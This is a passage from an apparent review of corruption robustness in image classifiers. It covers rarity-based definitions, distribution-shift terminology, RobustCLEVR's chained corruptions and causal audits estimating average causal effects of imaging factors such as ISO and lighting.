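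For a single ordered quantity, a simple repair is to use the probability of everything beyond a certain point. Visibility below 0.1 km and thickness above 10 describe the same fog, so they have the same probability. But exceptionally clear air is rare too, so somebody has to decide that only the foggy end counts, based on what damages an image rather than on rarity.

Rare conditions are often harmless. A rainbow behind a street sign is less common than rain, but it barely makes the sign harder to read. If three quarters of the rare images are harmless in this way and a model classifies 95% of them correctly, but the rest show snow and it classifies only 40% of those correctly, its accuracy over all rare images is about 81%. Someone who saw only this average would miss most of the problem with snow.

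Common conditions can also lower accuracy. Suppose a camera takes 40% of its pictures at night, and the classifier is right 95% of the time by day and 60% at night. Night is too frequent to count as a corruption under any small $\delta$, but the same dark, noisy pictures would count as corrupted if the camera worked mainly by day. One can defend this result because the failures at night lower overall accuracy to 81%, which people are likely to notice, whereas an average can hide rare failures. Still, it is odd that whether a dark picture counts as corrupted depends on how often the camera is used at night.

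Whether a condition counts as a corruption also depends on the period considered. If it snows on 1% of days in a year and all of them are in January, it snows on about 12% of January days. With $\delta$ at 5%, snow is a corruption over the whole year but not over January alone.

Drenkow and colleagues chose rarity partly because rare conditions are unlikely to be in the training data, where a network could learn to handle them. How rare a condition must be depends on the size of the dataset. To have a 95% chance of being absent from 5,000 random images, a condition must occur in about one in 100,000 images or fewer. For two billion images, the limit is about one in 40 billion. Hardly any ordinary corruption is that rare, so for models trained on web data the threshold would no longer separate familiar conditions from unfamiliar ones.

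Drenkow and colleagues treat a test as a distribution shift if its condition has a probability of exactly zero in the assumed distribution. It is impossible to tell by observation whether a probability is zero or just very small, yet the same snow test is a corruption test if the probability of snow is one in a billion and a shift if it is zero. Artificial corruptions may also have zero probability, because a camera might never produce exactly the elastic distortions in ImageNet-C. The review found that studies linked their artificial corruptions to real rare conditions loosely, if at all.

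Drenkow and Unberath (2023), in *RobustCLEVR*, a later benchmark built on the same kind of causal model, tie corruption to damage. Each corruption has a severity $\gamma$, and the corrupted image must become less similar to the original as $\gamma$ increases:

$$\gamma_i > \gamma_j \;\Rightarrow\; m\big(x, c(x;\gamma_i)\big) < m\big(x, c(x;\gamma_j)\big)$$

Here $m$ measures similarity, and a severity of 0 leaves the image unchanged. A corruption can then be common or rare. Leaving rarity out of the definition is better because rarity is a poor way to decide whether an image is corrupted, though it is a good reason to test a condition separately.

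### Covariate shift and domain generalisation

Researchers usually classify distribution shifts by what changes between the training and test data. In a covariate shift, some images become more or less frequent, but the probability of each label for a given image stays the same:

$$p_{\text{test}}(x)\neq p_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)$$

In a concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes as well. Domain generalisation is a task rather than a type of shift. A model trains on one or more domains, such as photographs from certain countries, and must then work on a new domain without having seen any of its data.

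| Term | What changes | Example for street signs |
|---|---|---|
| Rare condition | Nothing in the world; the tester selects unlikely cases | A test with extra snow |
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of image occurs | A move to a snowier region |
| Concept shift | The right label for the same image | A symbol has another meaning abroad |
| Semantic shift | The classes themselves | A sign that is not on the list of labels |
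| Domain generalisation | The domain, after training has ended | Training in one country, testing in another |

A test with extra snow also fits the formula for covariate shift between training and test data. In Drenkow and colleagues' model, so does every intervention on the environment, the sensor or rendering, because the label depends only on the image and the task. The review also describes other causal work that treats covariate shift as the result of an intervention. Corruption tests and covariate shifts therefore overlap mathematically, and the difference is the claim that the real distribution has stayed the same.

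The overlap is incomplete if labels record what was really in front of the camera. Suppose dense fog turns every picture the same plain grey, and 20% of foggy scenes contain a pedestrian. In clear weather, 1% of pictures show a wall of that same grey with no pedestrian. If fog occurs 1% of the time, about 10% of the grey pictures contain a pedestrian, but if a tester raises the share of fog to 50%, about 20% do. The tester only added fog, but $p(y\mid x)$ has changed because the same grey image is now about twice as likely to contain a pedestrian.

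Other authors use "shift" for more than real changes. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) counts weather, lighting and poor image quality as distribution shift, but lists noise and sensor damage under a separate kind of robustness. Dünkel and colleagues use "nuisance shifts" for changes such as snow that alter the distribution of images within a class. In medical imaging, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "covariate shift" for changes in how a scanner acquires images and "concept shift" for changes in the clinical meaning of image features.

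Corruption robustness is also only loosely related to domain generalisation. One study in the review treats corruption robustness as generalisation from a single training domain. This works if foggy pictures count as a new domain and the training data contain none of them. But domain generalisation also covers changes that are not corruptions, such as from photographs to drawings, and it does not require specifying how severe or likely a change is.

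An artificial intervention can help predict the effects of a real shift. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to show what a patient's scan would look like from a different scanner, or with a different recorded sex, while keeping the anatomy largely the same. In tests of three network designs on chest X-rays and mammograms, these altered scans predicted performance on real data from changed conditions substantially better than conventional image perturbations did. The intervention's resemblance to the real change mattered more than whether the test counted as a corruption or a shift.

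### Corruptions that depend on one another

ImageNet-C applies each corruption separately, but in real photographs they often occur together. Exposure time, aperture and ISO (how strongly the camera amplifies its signal) form what photographers call the exposure triangle. In dim light, a longer exposure blurs moving objects, a wider aperture puts more of the scene out of focus, and a higher ISO adds noise. Shortening the exposure reduces motion blur but then requires a higher ISO, which makes the picture noisier.

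*RobustCLEVR* includes such dependencies. Its images are computer-generated scenes of simple objects, which the models have to separate without labelled training data. Their score is the average overlap between each object's predicted and true regions, where 100% means a perfect match. In one version of the benchmark, Drenkow and Unberath apply each corruption alone. In another, they apply seven in a chain, and the severity of each depends on the one before it.

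With motion blur alone, the model SPAIR scored 47.0% and the model GNM 40.1%. In the chain, after clouds, blur, a brightness change, lens distortion and motion blur, SPAIR scored 36.7% and GNM 47.0%. Combining corruptions may not be the only cause of this reversal, because the chain also changes how severe each corruption is. GNM did better after these five corruptions than after motion blur alone, which suggests that the motion blur in the chain was weaker.

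Drenkow and Unberath also tested whether including rare corruptions in training helps models. They trained each model once on clean scenes only and once on scenes in which each corruption type had a 1% probability. Most models did worse with the corrupted scenes included. One model, IODINE, fell from 64.7% to 28.8% on clean images. SPAIR's clean score fell slightly, from 71.6% to 70.8%, but its score under the brightness change rose from 29.0% to 62.4%.

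They conclude that robustness is not only a problem of conditions missing from the training data. The evidence for this is weak, since scores in their experiments vary a lot between training runs. A model called SPACE scored 12.3% on clean images after training on clean scenes, although the same method had reached about 51% in their earlier experiments. They trained only two models per method, so IODINE's loss could also be due to an unlucky run.

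### Causal audits

Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, use causal models to measure how much each cause of image damage affects a classifier. For lighting or ISO, they ask how accuracy would change if every picture had one value of that factor instead of another. This is the average causal effect:

$$\text{ACE}(V: v\to\tilde v) = \mathbb{E}\big[M\mid do(V=\tilde v)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M\mid do(V=v)\big]$$

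$V$ is the factor, $v$ is its normal value and $\tilde v$ is its changed value. $M$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake. All other factors vary as they normally would, including those that $V$ influences. A classifier is robust to the factor if changing $V$ from $v$ to $\tilde v$ has an effect on $M$ that is close to zero. The definition needs no threshold for rarity, so it also works for a camera that takes 40% of its pictures at night.

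The effect can differ greatly from the result of a simple comparison of pictures. Suppose a camera usually selects a low ISO in bright light and a high ISO in dim light, and half of its 2,000 pictures come from each.

| | Low ISO | High ISO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 95% of 900 pictures | 90% of 100 pictures | −5 points |
| Dim light | 75% of 100 pictures | 70% of 900 pictures | −5 points |
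| All pictures | 93% | 72% | −21 points |

Most of the 21-point difference is due to dim light. Raising the ISO without changing the light causes a drop of only five points, so the average causal effect is −5.

Drenkow and colleagues estimate the effect from ordinary pictures, without having to control the camera:

1. Draw a causal graph of the imaging factors.
2. Use the graph to find the factors $w$ that have to be held constant, such as lighting in the ISO example.
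3. Train a model $\hat\mu(w,v)$ to predict whether the classifier is right from those factors and the value of $V$. They use a random forest.
4. For every picture, predict the result with $\tilde v$ and with $v$, and average the differences:

$$\widehat{\text{ACE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat\mu(w_i,\tilde v)-\hat\mu(w_i,v)\big]$$

The method requires a record of every factor that has to be held constant, and enough pictures with each value of $V$. Enough pictures are hard to get when a condition is rare. If 1% of 10,000 pictures show snow, there are only 100 snow pictures, and an accuracy of 40% on them has a standard error of about five percentage points.

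### What the audits found

Drenkow and colleagues simulated ten imaging domains to check the estimates against true values. Each domain had five corruptions, with severities of 0, 1 or 2, linked by a random causal graph. They applied the combined corruptions to 50,000 ImageNet images per domain and tested the networks ResNet-50, ConvNext-B and Swin-B. To find the true effect of a corruption, they fixed its severity at 0 and then at 1, generating new images each time.

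The average effect was about −5 points. These are some of the effects for ResNet-50, in percentage points:

| Corruption | Alone | Domain 0 | Domain 1 | Domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | −10.6 | −7.0 | −4.8 | −4.7 |
| Gaussian noise | −16.7 | | −5.9 | −4.1 |
| Impulse noise | −29.1 | −7.0 | −12.4 | |
| Shot noise | −19.0 | −3.6 | | −13.6 |
| Pixelation | −12.8 | −5.3 | −3.9 | |

Every corruption did less additional harm in combination than alone. One likely reason is that the other corruptions had already caused the network to make errors, so it had fewer correct answers left to lose. A small effect can therefore mean that a network is robust to the corruption or that its images are already badly damaged. Every factor would have zero effect on a classifier that always gives the same label.

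The ranking of the networks also changed. Pixelation alone lowered accuracy by 12.8 points for ResNet-50 and 9.4 for Swin-B, but in domain 0, ResNet-50 lost 5.3 points and Swin-B lost 9.1. Testing corruptions in isolation would therefore have wrongly suggested that Swin-B was more robust to pixelation in that domain.

The estimates missed the true effects by an average of 0.91 points for ConvNext-B, 0.76 for ResNet-50 and 0.79 for Swin-B. They are accurate enough to detect a loss of 12 points but not to distinguish an effect of half a point from zero, so "close to zero" needs a stated tolerance of at least a point or two.

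Drenkow and colleagues then repeated the estimates with wrong causal graphs. The average error grew by about 0.4 points with up to four arrows missing, and by at most 0.04 points with up to four extra arrows. Four missing arrows is a large mistake, because the random graphs had only about five on average, out of a possible ten between five factors.

Extra arrows do little harm because they usually just lead the auditor to hold an unnecessary factor constant, but a missing arrow can lead the auditor to overlook one that needs to be held constant. In the ISO example, leaving out the arrow from lighting to ISO could change the estimate from −5 to −21. The small average error in the simulations therefore doesn't guarantee a small error for an individual factor. With up to four arrows missing, the errors had a standard deviation of more than one point for two of the networks. The experiment also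 didn't test cases where the auditor has no record of an important factor.

In another experiment, Drenkow and colleagues used rendering software to imitate a camera, varying lighting, exposure and aperture according to the exposure triangle. The models again had to separate simple objects. GNM and SPAIR had nearly the same average overlap, 57.8% and 57.5%, but the change in lighting had an effect of 12.7 points on GNM and only 3.1 on SPAIR. IODINE was even less sensitive, with no effect larger than 2.7 points, but its average overlap was only 42.9%. Like a drop in accuracy, these effects are useful only alongside average performance.

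None of these experiments used real photographs taken under varying conditions. Public datasets rarely include enough camera settings, partly because their creators remove them for privacy. Owners of a working system could record the settings themselves.

An audit also applies only to the mix of conditions it covers. Suppose a higher ISO costs two points of accuracy in bright light and 12 in dim light. If half the pictures are dim, the average effect is −7 points. After a move to a place where 80% are dim, it is −10 points, even though the same classifier behaves as before in each kind of light. Reporting the effect separately for bright and dim light would avoid this, and Drenkow and colleagues suggest such conditional effects for future work.
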